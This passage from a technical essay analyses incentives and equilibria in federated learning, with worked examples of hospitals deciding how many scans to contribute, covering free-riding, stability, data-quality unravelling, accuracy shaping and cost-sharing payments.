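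Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule to replace plain sharing. They note that it has an equilibrium in which no one contributes, but think this unlikely in practice because everyone does worse in it. This may be too optimistic, because a hospital can know that everyone would be better off contributing and still doubt that five others will. Laboratory experiments are needed to show how often groups overcome such doubts.

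They also suggest that the platform running the federation could collect some data itself. Under plain sharing, a token amount would not be enough. But if the platform commits to 313 scans, any hospital would top up the total even if the others contributed nothing, so the empty equilibrium disappears. The hospitals then supply the remaining 312 scans, and the platform pays about $200,000, half the cost of the dataset. Each further scan from the platform replaces one from the hospitals, so the total stays at 625 until the platform supplies all of it.

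Platform data can also help when one hospital's scans cost less than every other hospital's. If its scans cost $600 and the others' cost $640, the only equilibrium without platform data is that no hospital contributes any. With 300 scans from the platform, the cheapest hospital would add about 350 of its own. The others would still free-ride, but the group would have a model.

### When no number of participants is enough

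The equal-cost exception has a limit. The accuracy curve is steepest just above the minimum viable dataset, where its slope is

$$a'\!\left(\frac{4k}{A^2}\right) = \frac{A^3}{8k} .$$

If a data point costs more than this limit, every contributor would gain by cutting back whenever the total amount of data is large enough to give a useful model. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to contribute nothing, however many participants there are. In the example, the limit is 0.00125, or $1,250 per scan.

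If a scan costs $2,160, hospitals collect none under plain sharing, because each scan adds at most $1,250 to the value for the hospital that pays for it. Sixty-four hospitals acting as one would collect 4,444 scans and gain $550,000 each. Data from the platform would not help either, because hospitals would add no scans of their own, however many there already were.

Just below the limit, more hospitals must take part to break even. At $1,000 per scan, the hospitals would collect 464 scans for a model worth 0.07, and at least seven of them would have to share the cost. The table compares three prices for hospitals that have equal costs and divide the scans equally.

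| Cost per scan | One hospital alone | Eight under plain sharing | Eight acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $270 | 1,111 scans, gain 0.10 | 1,111 scans, gain 0.36 each | 4,444 scans, gain 0.55 each |
| $640 | None | 625 scans, gain 0.15 each; or none | 2,500 scans, gain 0.40 each |
| $2,160 | None | None | 1,111 scans, gain 0.10 each |

A licensing rule changes these results because it can make every hospital's contribution necessary. Suppose a regulator allows only models with an accuracy of at least 0.8, which takes 10,000 scans. If 64 hospitals supply about 156 scans each, the model just qualifies. If any hospital sends fewer, the model is unlicensed and worth nothing to anyone. At $2,160 per scan, each hospital pays 0.34 and receives a model worth 0.8, so all of them keep contributing.

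The rule can even make hospitals better off. At $640 per scan, 16 hospitals without a regulator would collect 625 scans between them and gain about 0.18 each. With the rule, they could collect 625 scans each and gain 0.40 each. But the collaboration would be harder to start. No hospital would pay for more than 1,250 scans to get a model worth 0.8, so each would join only if the others promised at least 8,750. The argument also depends on the hospitals knowing fairly exactly how much data the licence requires. If they are unsure, each can hope that the group will meet the requirement without its share.

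### Participants with different costs

Hospitals are unlikely to have exactly equal costs in practice, and a small difference is enough to destroy the equilibrium at 625 scans. Suppose one of the eight hospitals pays $630 per scan and the others still pay $640. The hospital with the lower cost wants a total of about 632 scans, so it adds seven. The others then reduce their own contributions to bring the total back to 625, the lower-cost hospital adds more scans to replace them, and this continues until it is paying so much of the total cost that it quits.

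The theorem correctly identifies the end point, but the incentives to move towards it are tiny. The cheaper hospital gains only about $33 from its first seven extra scans. Hospital managers might not notice that amount, let alone renegotiate a research agreement over it, so nearly equal hospitals might keep an equal split for a long time even though it is not strictly an equilibrium.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the cheapest participant could supply the whole dataset at a constant price, whereas a hospital that treats a rare disease has a limited number of patients. Suppose each of the eight hospitals has 100 suitable patients, and the price of a scan rises in steps of $5 from $610 at the cheapest hospital to $645 at the most expensive. The six cheapest hospitals then supply all 100 of their scans, the seventh supplies 25, and the eighth free-rides. The total is again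 625 scans, but this equilibrium does not require any two hospitals to have the same cost.

Costs can also rise gradually. Murhekar and colleagues consider this natural, because a participant that can choose will collect its cheapest records first. Suppose there are four large hospitals and four small ones, and the first scan costs each of them almost nothing. Each further scan costs $5.12 more than the one before at a large hospital and $20.48 more at a small one. In one equilibrium, the large hospitals supply 125 scans each and the small ones about 31. The last scan at each hospital costs $640, which equals the value it adds to the model for that hospital. The large hospitals gain 0.16 each and the small ones 0.19.

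No hospital would attempt this task alone. Even at a large hospital, the 400th scan would cost about $2,050, while the next one could add at most $1,250 in value. This example shows that the free-riding theorem does not carry over unchanged to rising marginal costs, although Karimireddy and colleagues write that their framework and results extend to that case. Free-riding is also milder here, in that the total grows with the group. Doubling the number of hospitals raises the total by about a third under plain sharing and by about three quarters if they act as one.

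Economists found a similar pattern in voluntary giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses people who divide their income between private spending and a public good. The more someone gives, the less they have left for everything else, so each further dollar is harder to give up. This works like a rising marginal cost, and several people with different incomes can contribute at once. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews the model and shows that, when everyone has the same preferences, only people with incomes above a critical level contribute, and they all end up with the same private consumption. In a very large population, only the richest give.

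In this model, a funder such as a government cannot change the total by moving a modest sum from one contributor to another, because the recipient gives more and the other gives less by the same amount. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also examine how much a government's own spending on the good displaces private contributions, as the platform's scans displace the hospitals' scans.

Karimireddy and colleagues' model has a single equilibrium, while the hospital example has two, one in which hospitals contribute and one in which none do. The difference arises because the hospitals' accuracy curve starts flat. If value rose from the first scan and each scan added less than the one before, a hospital would refuse to start alone only if its first scan was not worth the cost. That scan would add even less to a pool that already had data, so the hospital would not contribute there either. This holds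 whether each scan costs the same or later scans cost more. For curves of this shape, Karimireddy and colleagues are right that plain sharing cannot make hospitals take on a problem that none would attempt alone. Most measured learning curves appear to have this shape, so the exceptions matter mainly where a weak model is unusable in practice.

### Deciding whether to join

Many hospitals already hold labelled data for other reasons, so they only have to decide whether to join a federation. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*, Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2023) treat this decision like subscribing to a telephone service, which becomes more useful as more people have it. Each participant has a fixed dataset and a fixed cost of joining, which may include fees, communication and lost privacy. Everyone starts with the same expectation of how much data the federation will have, and joins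 if they expect the gain to exceed their cost. Everyone then sees the actual total and decides again.

Suppose 16 hospitals hold 100 scans each, too few for any of them to train a useful model alone. Joining costs the first hospital $30,000, the second $60,000, and so on up to $480,000. If everybody expects five members, the model is worth about $106,000 to each hospital, and only three join. Three hospitals have too few scans for a useful model, so they leave. If everybody expects seven members, the model is worth $244,000 to each hospital, and eight join. The eighth member raises the model's value enough to attract a ninth, and eventually all 16 join.

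At six members, expectations are exactly fulfilled, but one more hospital sends the federation towards 16 members and one fewer sends it towards zero. Hu and colleagues call such a point a tipping point. They prove that participation moves away from tipping points and settles at a stable equilibrium, and they assume that an empty federation is always a stable equilibrium.

A server can therefore stop paying once the federation is past the tipping point. In the example, it could cover the joining costs of the seven hospitals with the lowest costs for $840,000, while paying all 16 would cost $4.08 million. The seven would stay without further payment because the model is already worth more to each of them than the cost of joining. A credible promise to refund them if too few others joined might achieve the same at no cost to the server. But the saving depends on how costs are distributed. In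 a case Hu and colleagues describe, each new member's cost exactly matches its gain, so the server has to pay everyone.

No one can free-ride in this theoretical model, because outsiders do not get the shared model and members cannot reduce their contributions. The only obstacle is that hospitals may expect too few others to join. A federation may be close to this case if it can verify what data its members hold and needs no new data from them.

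Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, remove the joining cost as well. Participants compare the error of the shared model with that of a model trained on their own data. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to join, but a fragile one, because a participant that joins alone gets its own model back and loses nothing. If everyone's data come from the same source, a second participant gains by joining, and so does each later one. If the data differ, a group with similar data may join while the others stay out.

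### Repeated participation

Federations often train new models over several years, so members can punish free-riders in later rounds. Suppose the eight hospitals agree to collect 313 new scans each for every new model, and to stop contributing for good if anyone sends less. A hospital that cheats gains 0.57 instead of 0.40 in that round, and nothing afterward. It does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values the next round at least 30% as much as the current one. The empty equilibrium makes the threat believable, because no hospital gains by contributing alone once the others have stopped.

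Members that think only about the current round will not achieve this. Yi and colleagues study such members, who decide each round whether to take part and know little about one another's data. They propose a simple decision rule that needs no central coordinator and brings the group close to an equilibrium of the one-round game in a finite number of rounds. Repetition helps these members find an equilibrium without improving it. Yi and colleagues also describe an earlier repeated model in which a cooperative strategy minimizes the number of free-riders, but participants cannot leave.

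Gradual adjustment can also lead to the wrong equilibrium. Murhekar and colleagues prove that participants who repeatedly adjust their contributions to raise their utility will quickly come close to an equilibrium, but the proof requires returns to diminish from the first data point. With the flat start, eight hospitals that begin by contributing fewer than 400 scans in total would gain nothing from adding a few more, so each would cut back until it contributed none.

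## Equilibrium theory when participants' data differ

The eight hospitals in the running example valued every scan equally, wherever it came from. In practice, a hospital's own scans usually help it more, because they show its own patients on its own machines. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* represents this with a relevance weight $w_{ij}$, which is the value to participant $i$ of one data point from participant $j$. A data point of its own counts as 1, so hospital $i$ has the equivalent of

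$$m_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, m_j$$

scans of its own. Procaccia and colleagues checked the premise on handwriting samples and found that a model served a writer better when more of the training data came from that writer.

Suppose that another hospital's scan is worth half as much to a hospital as its own. At $640 per scan, each hospital still wants the equivalent of 625 of its own scans. If all eight collect the same number, $m$, then $m + 7 \times 0.5m = 625$, so each collects about 139. With interchangeable scans, 78 each would have been enough. Free-riding is weaker because the others' scans are an imperfect substitute. The equilibrium is also less sensitive to cost differences. With interchangeable scans, it broke down if a single hospital paid $630 instead of $640. When others' scans are worth half as much, that hospital collects about 151 scans and the others about 137 each.

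However, each hospital gains 0.11 instead of 0.15, because it has to buy more scans to reach the same accuracy. If the scans are even less relevant, with a weight $w$ below one seventh, nobody contributes. A hospital contributes only if the others supply the equivalent of at least 312.5 scans, which is half of the 625. For every scan of its own, the seven others supply the equivalent of $7w$, so they supply at least half only if $7w \ge 1$.

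### Stable and envy-free arrangements

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, asked whether self-interested participants would accept the shares of work that an efficient collaboration assigns them. In their framework, participants do not weigh accuracy against cost. Each has an accuracy target and wants to reach it with as little data as possible. If $u_i$ is the accuracy that participant $i$ gets from everyone's contributions, its requirement is

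$$u_i(m_1, \dots, m_k) \ge \mu_i .$$

An arrangement in which everybody meets their target is a *stable equilibrium* if nobody could contribute less and still meet their target. It is *envy-free* if nobody could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still meet their target.

Suppose two clinics each need the equivalent of 100 scans, and the other clinic's scans count half. If both collect 100, neither envies the other, but each has the equivalent of 150 and could cut back to 50 and still have enough. If both collect 67, the arrangement is both envy-free and stable. Equal contributions are always envy-free as long as they are large enough, so an envy-free arrangement always exists. Standard federated averaging produces arrangements of this kind, and in Blum and colleagues' tests on handwritten letters they were far from stable.

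A stable equilibrium exists if each participant's own data always raises its accuracy at or above some minimum rate, and if there is a limit on how fast other participants' data can raise it. The minimum each participant needs to contribute then changes smoothly as the others change their contributions, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one combination of contributions at which no participant wants to change its own.

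### Three clinics that never settle

Blum and colleagues also constructed a case with no stable equilibrium. Three clinics, A, B and C, each see a single kind of case, which comes in one of two versions. A coin toss decides which version each clinic has. The correct diagnosis at B depends on A's version, at C on B's, and at A on C's. One labelled case from A therefore shows the correct diagnosis at A. It also shows A's version, which determines the correct diagnosis at B, but it doesn't help C. Each clinic requires perfect accuracy and contributes either one case or none.

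| Clinics that contribute | Clinics without a good model | Clinics that could stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | None |
| A | C | None |
| A and B | None | B |
| A, B and C | None | Any one of them |

The other combinations follow the same pattern. If A and B contribute, B can stop, because A's case is enough for both. That leaves C without a good model, so C contributes. C's case also serves A, so A stops, which leaves B without a good model, and so on. In every arrangement that satisfies all three clinics, one of them can stop contributing.

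This instability arises because contributions are indivisible. In a larger version of the example, each clinic's cases plus those of the clinic before it in the cycle must reach an odd number, such as 5. The contributions would balance at 2.5 cases each, but a clinic cannot contribute half a case. Half a scan would matter little to hospitals with thousands of scans, so instability is more plausible when contributions come in large lumps, for example when a hospital must contribute its whole archive or stay out.

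Procaccia and colleagues use a similar cycle to show that their model may have no equilibrium in fixed contributions either, although one always exists if participants can randomise. Randomising gives the three clinics no more on average than learning alone. Suppose a good model is worth 1 to each clinic and a labelled case costs 0.4. A clinic that contributes gains 0.6, as it would alone. A clinic that does not contribute gains 1 if the clinic before it contributes and nothing otherwise, so the two choices are equally good on average if the clinic before it contributes 60% of the time. In the only equilibrium, each clinic contributes with a probability of 60%, gains 0.6 on average and has a 16% chance of ending up without a good model.

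*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping the accuracy targets and returning to a smooth payoff minus a cost. An equilibrium then exists again if returns diminish from the first data point, and it is unique if, roughly speaking, participants respond more to their own contributions than to everyone else's. In the paper's version of federated averaging, participants adjust the size of their datasets after every round and gradually approach the equilibrium. Like Murhekar and colleagues' convergence result, the guarantee does not cover accuracy curves that start flat.

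### What stability can cost

A stable arrangement may use far more data than necessary. The *price of stability* is the least data that any stable arrangement uses, divided by the least data needed to meet everyone's target. Blum and colleagues prove that this ratio can be on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ participants.

Their example has one central participant whose data overlap with everybody else's. The participants could be a central hospital and 100 specialist hospitals, each of which needs the equivalent of 100 scans of its own. The specialists form ten groups of ten. A scan from the central hospital is worth 0.1 to every specialist. A specialist's scan is worth 0.1 to the central hospital and to the other nine specialists in its group, and nothing to the rest.

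The solution with the fewest scans is for the central hospital to collect 1,000, which gives every specialist the equivalent of 100. However, the central hospital needs only 100 for itself and would cut back. The specialists would then have to collect their own, and the 100 specialists' scans would be enough for the central hospital to meet its target without collecting any. In the stable equilibrium, it collects none and each specialist collects about 53, for a total of about 5,260, more than five times the minimum. With 10,000 specialists in 100 groups and correspondingly smaller overlaps, the equilibrium total is about 50 times the minimum.

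Requiring envy-freeness instead hardly reduces the total number of scans. The central hospital meets its target so easily that it would envy any specialist that collected fewer scans, so it can't collect more than the specialists do. In the best envy-free arrangement, all 101 hospitals collect 50 scans each.

These are worst cases. Blum and colleagues also prove a result for models like this one, in which the weighted contributions add up. If all participants have the same target and the weights are symmetric and satisfy a technical condition, a stable equilibrium in which everyone contributes uses the least total data that can meet everyone's target. Under these conditions, waste can occur only if somebody contributes nothing. That cannot happen if the weights of the others' data add up to less than 1 for every participant, because a participant who contributed nothing would fall short even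 if each of the others contributed as much data as they would need alone.

### Alice and Bob

A wasteful equilibrium can exist even when another equilibrium requires less data. Procaccia and colleagues describe two participants, Alice and Bob, who are like the two clinics with opposite mixes of conditions. Each sees the other's usual kind of case with probability $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error they are willing to accept.

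If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, one case from each of them covers both kinds with a probability of 96%, which is enough if they want to be 95% sure. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 cases to be 95% sure of seeing a kind that makes up 2% of her cases. She cannot manage with fewer, and Bob has no reason to help, so this is also an equilibrium. In general, the free-riding equilibrium requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ cases, compared with two in the cooperative equilibrium.

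The price of stability in this example is still 1, because it compares the optimum with the best equilibrium. Procaccia and colleagues show that it can grow without limit using a different example, in which Bob's data are valuable only to Alice. Suppose Alice sees 1,000 kinds of case equally often, and either all of them are harmless or exactly one is dangerous. One in 2,000 of Bob's cases is of a special type that is dangerous exactly when one of Alice's kinds is. Both accept an error of one in 2,000, so Bob can misjudge the special type and still meet his target, and he therefore never contributes data.

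To be 95% sure of having seen all 1,000 kinds, Alice needs about 9,900 cases. If Bob examined about 6,000 of his own, she would need only about 3,000, enough to find the dangerous kind if there is one. Together they would examine about 9,000, a saving of only about 10%. The ratio of the first total to the second rises as the accepted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the number of kinds grows, but only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At 95% confidence, it reaches 2 when the accepted error is about one in 6.5 million. For realistic targets, the core hospital is the more worrying example.

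In both cases, the participant whose data would help the others most barely needs more data itself. Procaccia and colleagues propose a planner who decides what everyone contributes and reimburses them for it.

### Participants who cannot manage alone

Blum et al. and Procaccia et al. both assume self-sufficiency, meaning that every participant could reach its target with its own data. Procaccia et al. also require that doing so would cost less than the model is worth. These assumptions exclude the hospitals that need federated learning most.

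The assumption is essential to Blum and colleagues' existence proof. They look for an equilibrium in which each participant contributes between zero and the amount it would need alone. Because other participants' data never hurt, no participant needs to contribute more than that amount. Every best response therefore stays within the range, and the fixed-point theorem applies. A hospital that needs 400 scans but has only 100 patients cannot supply the amount it would need alone, so if the others send too little, no contribution it can make will meet its need.

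Procaccia and colleagues use self-sufficiency to limit each participant to a finite number of sensible choices, so that they can apply Nash's theorem on finite games. The number would be finite even without this assumption, because a participant is always better off contributing nothing than contributing more than the model is worth to them. The assumption matters more for what the equilibria look like. A self-sufficient participant without a good enough model would train one, so everybody meets their target in any equilibrium with fixed contributions. Without self-sufficiency, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

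Suppose a labelled case costs 1.2 and a good model is still worth 1 to each clinic. The three clinics would then stop cycling and contribute nothing, because no clinic will pay 1.2 for something worth 1 to it. This outcome is inefficient, since two cases would serve all three clinics at a cost of 2.4, for a total value of 3.

Alice and Bob may do better if neither can manage more than 100 cases. Bob can then no longer leave the work to Alice, because she would give up. Contributing one case each is still an equilibrium, since neither can stop without losing the model. Both contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, but the wasteful one, in which Bob leaves the work to Alice, no longer exists.

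The outcome is much worse for the specialist hospitals. Suppose each has only 40 patients and a model that misses the target is worthless. Even if all the specialists contributed everything they had, each would have the equivalent of only 76 scans from its own group. The central hospital would have to add 240 scans to bring them up to 100, but it would send nothing because it would already have the equivalent of 400. The specialists therefore contribute nothing, and the central hospital collects 100 scans for itself. Only the central hospital gets a good model, although 1,000 scans from it would have been enough for all 100 specialists as well. The price of stability does not measure this loss, because it only compares arrangements in which everyone meets their target.

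The result about small overlaps does not carry over either. Weights that add up to less than 1 ensure that all self-sufficient participants contribute, but under the same condition none of the eight hospitals at the start of this section contributes.

### Choosing partners

A participant that dislikes its group may be able to form a smaller one. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analyse data holders that have fixed datasets and choose whom to train with. Collecting and sharing data cost them nothing, so they care only about the expected error on their own cases. Donahue and Kleinberg calculate this error exactly for simple tasks such as estimating an average.

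Suppose each hospital wants to estimate its own patients' average recovery time. Let $\mu_e$ be the variance of recovery times between patients at the same hospital, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true averages between hospitals. If $M$ hospitals with $n$ patients each combine their estimates, the expected squared error for each is

$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn} + \sigma^2\, \frac{M-1}{M} .$$

The first term is the error from having too few patients (variance), which shrinks as the group grows. The second is the error from including patients who differ from one's own (bias), which increases with group size. A larger group lowers the total error when $n$ is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ and raises it when $n$ is above. With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the threshold is 10 patients per hospital. Three hospitals with 5 patients each would reduce their error from 2 to 1.33 by learning together, while three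 with 25 each would increase theirs from 0.4 to 0.8.

Hospitals of different sizes can disagree about whom to include. The table gives the errors for two small hospitals, A and B, with 5 patients each, and a large hospital, C, with 25.

| Groups | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
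| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would like exactly one small partner. But B does better with A than with C, because C's 25 patients pull the shared estimate towards C's average. C does slightly better alone than with both A and B, so it won't join them. The only stable outcome is for A and B to work together without C.

This is fairly good news for hospitals with scarce data. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if no hospital has more than $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ patients, the full group is stable, meaning that no subset could leave and make all its members better off. The hospitals that leave are those that can manage without the others, but their departure can still hurt small hospitals if a useful model requires the large hospitals' data.

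Personalised models reduce the conflict. If each hospital can mix the shared estimate with its own in any proportion, no hospital gains by leaving alone, though several small ones may gain by leaving together. If each can choose a separate weight for every partner's estimate, the full group is best for every hospital, because it can give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero. Setting the weights well requires at least rough knowledge of $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$.

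Donahue and Kleinberg, in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, also measured how much is lost when holders form their own groups. They proved that the total error in a stable grouping, with each holder's error weighted by the size of its dataset, is never more than nine times the lowest possible. There is no such limit when all holders work alone or all work together. A simple procedure finds the grouping with the lowest total error by starting with the smallest holder and adding the others in order of size until the next one would do better alone. For the three hospitals in the table, this puts A and B together and leaves C out, so the stable grouping is also the best one.

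### When nobody can see the quality of the data

In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, everyone knows how much data the others have, and nobody's data are known to be worse than average. In practice, a hospital may know that it labeled its data carelessly or that its scanner is old, while its partners do not. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling, the average falls, and more owners withdraw.

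Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, show that a federation can collapse in this way. In their setting, all participants want a model for the same target population, but their data deviate from it by different amounts. An aggregator collects data to maximise the total benefit. If it knew everyone's data quality, it would admit everybody but take data only from those with the best data. It would ask most of these contributors for as much data as they would give before preferring to work alone. Those with better data would give less, because they benefit less from adding the others' data.

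If the aggregator has to rely on participants' own reports of their data quality, they all have a reason to exaggerate so that it will ask them to contribute less. When they all claim the best possible quality, the aggregator asks each for the same amount. That amount is so high that a participant does as well as it would alone only if the group's data are, on average, as good as its own. Participants with better data than the average would therefore do better alone.

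Suppose four contributing hospitals have data that deviate by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. The average is 2.5, so the hospital with the best data leaves. The average of the remaining three is 3, so the hospital at 2 leaves, and then the one at 3. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium without randomisation, the group is either empty or consists only of the participant with the worst data.

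The collapse is complete because the aggregator leaves contributors no surplus. If it asked for less, a hospital with slightly better data than average could still gain by staying. Capitaine and colleagues also assume that every participant would collect data if working alone, and set aside the opposite case as pathological. A hospital with excellent scans but too few of them would lose its only chance of a useful model by leaving, so hospitals should have less reason to leave where data are scarce.

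Federations that mix large and small institutions are probably more vulnerable. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that pool data to improve detection and finds that those with more data or better signals need larger gains from the group to join. Without a rule that rewards each member for what it adds, the federation may unravel. Hidden costs may harm a federation in much the same way as hidden data quality. *Paid with Models* (2024) argues that if participants know only the probability distribution of one another's costs, no equilibrium exists in which anyone contributes data.

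Capitaine and colleagues address this by having the aggregator test participants' data instead of asking participants about its quality. The aggregator takes a small sample from each participant and compares it with a few trusted cases from the target population. For yes-or-no diagnoses, it can reverse all the labels in the sample, add the trusted cases and train a model on the mixture. If the participant's data agree with the trusted cases, the reversed labels contradict them and no model can fit both, so a good fit shows that the participant's data are poor. The aggregator then sets each participant's contribution based on the estimated quality of their data, with a margin so that no one leaves because of an estimation error.

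With high probability, this makes full participation an equilibrium without any payments. It may not be the only equilibrium, and several participants with good data might still gain by leaving together to form their own group. The test also requires trusted cases from the target population, which may be hard to find for a rare disease.

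## Theory of rules that reward contribution

Under plain sharing, a hospital that sends fewer scans still receives the same model as everyone else. A federation that wants more data can discourage small contributions by giving those who contribute little a weaker model or by using payments.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the quality of each participant's model depends on its own contribution. No money changes hands. The server knows what a data point costs participant $i$ and returns a model with accuracy

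$$
\begin{cases}
a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\
a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\
a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $m_i^*$ is the solo optimum, $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number, and $m_i^{\max}$ is the contribution at which the rising middle segment reaches the accuracy of the model trained on all the data.

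Suppose each of eight hospitals pays $270 per scan and, working alone, would collect 1,111 scans and gain 0.10. A hospital that sends up to 1,111 scans gets a model trained only on its own scans, because it needs no extra reward for data it would have collected anyway.

Beyond 1,111 scans, another scan would improve a solo model by less than it costs. The server makes up the difference with the other hospitals' data, so each further scan raises the model's accuracy by slightly more than the scan's cost of 0.00027. For example, a hospital that sends 2,000 scans gets a model with an accuracy of 0.64. Training that model takes 3,086 scans, so the server adds 1,086 from the others. At about 2,842 scans, the hospital has earned the full model and has no reason to send more. The eight hospitals together supply about 22,700 scans, compared with 1,111 under plain sharing.

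No other rule without payments can collect more. Suppose the other hospitals supply $S$ scans in total. By individual rationality, a hospital can always secure its solo utility, $u^* = a(m^*) - cm^*$. It will therefore send $m$ scans only if the model it gets is worth at least $u^* + cm$. The server cannot deliver anything better than the model trained on all the data, so

$$u^* + cm \le a(m + S).$$

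The largest $m$ that satisfies this is $m^{\max}$, the contribution that accuracy shaping collects. When the others supply more, the full model improves and $m^{\max}$ rises. Each data holder therefore contributes more when the others do, whereas under plain sharing it would contribute less.

### Crossing the threshold without a gain

At $640 per scan, no hospital would attempt the task alone, so $m^*$ and $u^*$ are both zero and the rising segment starts at the first scan. Eight identical hospitals contribute until

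$$a(M) = \frac{c}{8}M,$$

which gives a total of $M = 10{,}000$. Each hospital supplies 1,250 scans at a cost of 0.80 and gets a model worth 0.80. Under plain sharing they would supply 625 scans at most, and if they acted as one they would choose 2,500.

The rule can also succeed where plain sharing fails no matter how many participants join. At $2,160 per scan, 27 hospitals reach the same 10,000 scans by supplying about 370 each, again for a model worth exactly what they paid. For identical hospitals, accuracy shaping works whenever a coordinated group could at least break even, which requires at least two hospitals at $640 per scan and six at $2,160. Karimireddy and colleagues show that once there are at least $32ck/A^3$ participants, they supply at least $An/2c$ data points in total, however difficult the task.

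However, the hospitals are no better off than if they had never started. Compared with the coordinated plan, they spend $4.8 million on 7,500 extra scans, which make the model worth only $1.6 million more to them combined. The waste grows as more hospitals join. Sixty-four hospitals would collect about 93,000 scans, and each would pay about $935,000, which is all the model is worth to it. If they coordinated, they would stop at 10,000 scans and gain $700,000 each.

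Karimireddy and colleagues reply that the surplus goes to end users, who get a more accurate model. They argue that maximising data probably serves society best in the long run, even if free access would be better in the short run. In the example with eight hospitals, this is true only if patients and others outside the federation value the improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 at $3.2 million or more.

They also point out that the rule does not discourage participants from finding cheaper ways to collect data, because each ends up with the utility it would have had alone, which is higher when data are cheaper. This holds only for participants that would attempt the task alone. In the example, a hospital would do so only if its cost were below about $370 per scan, so one that cut its cost from $640 to $400 would gain nothing.

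A federation can leave hospitals some of the surplus. If the server raised the accuracy by 0.00192 per scan, three times the cost, a hospital would earn the full model with about 313 scans. The coordinated outcome, with 2,500 scans in total and a gain of 0.40 for each hospital, would then be an equilibrium. A generous slope also protects against errors in estimating the cost. If the server set the slope to match an estimated cost of $600 per scan when the actual cost was $640, hospitals would lose money on every scan and send none. If the estimate were $700 instead, they would supply about 9,000 scans and keep $68,000 each.

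### The equilibrium with no contributions

Karimireddy and colleagues claim that accuracy shaping has a unique equilibrium. This cannot be right for tasks nobody would attempt alone, because it is then also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing. No rule without payments can remove that equilibrium, because if the others send nothing, the best model a hospital can get is one trained on its own scans, which costs more than it is worth. For the same reason, the critical mass is 312.5 scans from the others, the same as under plain sharing.

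Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is for the platform to collect some data itself. This works better with accuracy shaping than under plain sharing, where the hospitals contribute one fewer scan for each scan the platform collects. With accuracy shaping, 313 scans from the platform would get the hospitals to start contributing, and would then raise each hospital's contribution from 1,250 scans to about 1,255, because the server could offer a slightly better model.

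### Withholding the full model

Federated averaging makes it hard to give anyone a weaker model, because the server sends every participant the current shared model each round. A hospital that contributed little could keep a late version and ignore the weaker one it received at the end. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, suggest training a separate model for each participant on the data it has earned. Encrypted software or secure hardware would hide the intermediate models. In equilibrium everyone gets the full model, so the extra training is needed only if somebody contributes too little.

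The threat works only if participants believe the server will carry it out. Karimireddy and colleagues assume it will. A federation that runs its own server may find the threat difficult to carry out, because once the full model exists, the federation loses nothing by giving it to a member that contributed too little.

Huang and colleagues extend accuracy shaping to participants, such as national registries of rare cancers, that care about different populations. Each participant decides which cases to collect and how many. In their linear model, free-riding can still be severe, and a similar threat gets participants to supply the most information.

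### When only the hospital knows its costs

If the server has to ask hospitals about their costs, they have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher stated cost earns them more accuracy per scan. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a server that knows only that a participant's cost is either low or high, and how likely each is. The server offers everyone the same curve relating accuracy to the amount of data contributed. The curve's slope is just above the high cost per data point up to some contribution, and just above the low cost after that. High-cost participants stop where the slope changes, while low-cost participants continue until they earn the full model.

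Suppose seven hospitals supply 8,750 scans, and the eighth pays either $640 or $400 per scan. If the slope of the reward schedule changes at 625 scans, a high-cost hospital stops there and gets a model worth $400,000, which equals its cost. A low-cost hospital could also stop there and gain $150,000, so the schedule has to leave it at least that much if it is to supply more. It supplies about 1,634 scans and gets the full model, worth about $800,000. If the hospital's cost were known in advance, the server could obtain about 2,018 scans and leave it no gain. Economists call the $150,000 that the hospital keeps an information rent.

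The high-cost hospital gets a weaker model even in equilibrium. If it received the full model in return for contributing 625 scans, a low-cost hospital would pretend to have high costs.

The best place for the slope to change depends on how common low costs are. In this example it is almost always at one extreme or the other, because a thousand extra scans barely improve the full model. If the chance of a low cost is below about 62%, the server collects the most data on average by asking for 1,250 scans whatever the cost. A low-cost hospital then keeps $300,000. Above 62%, the server collects more on average by asking for 2,018 scans and losing the hospital if its costs are high. (The paper's condition puts this switch at 38% because of an algebra error.) Maximising the expected amount of data can therefore exclude a hospital whose cases are expensive to collect.

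### Payments between members

Murhekar and colleagues give everyone the same model and use payments to share the costs. As Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, write the rule, participant $i$ receives

$$p_i = \beta\left(c_i m_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} c_j m_j\right).$$

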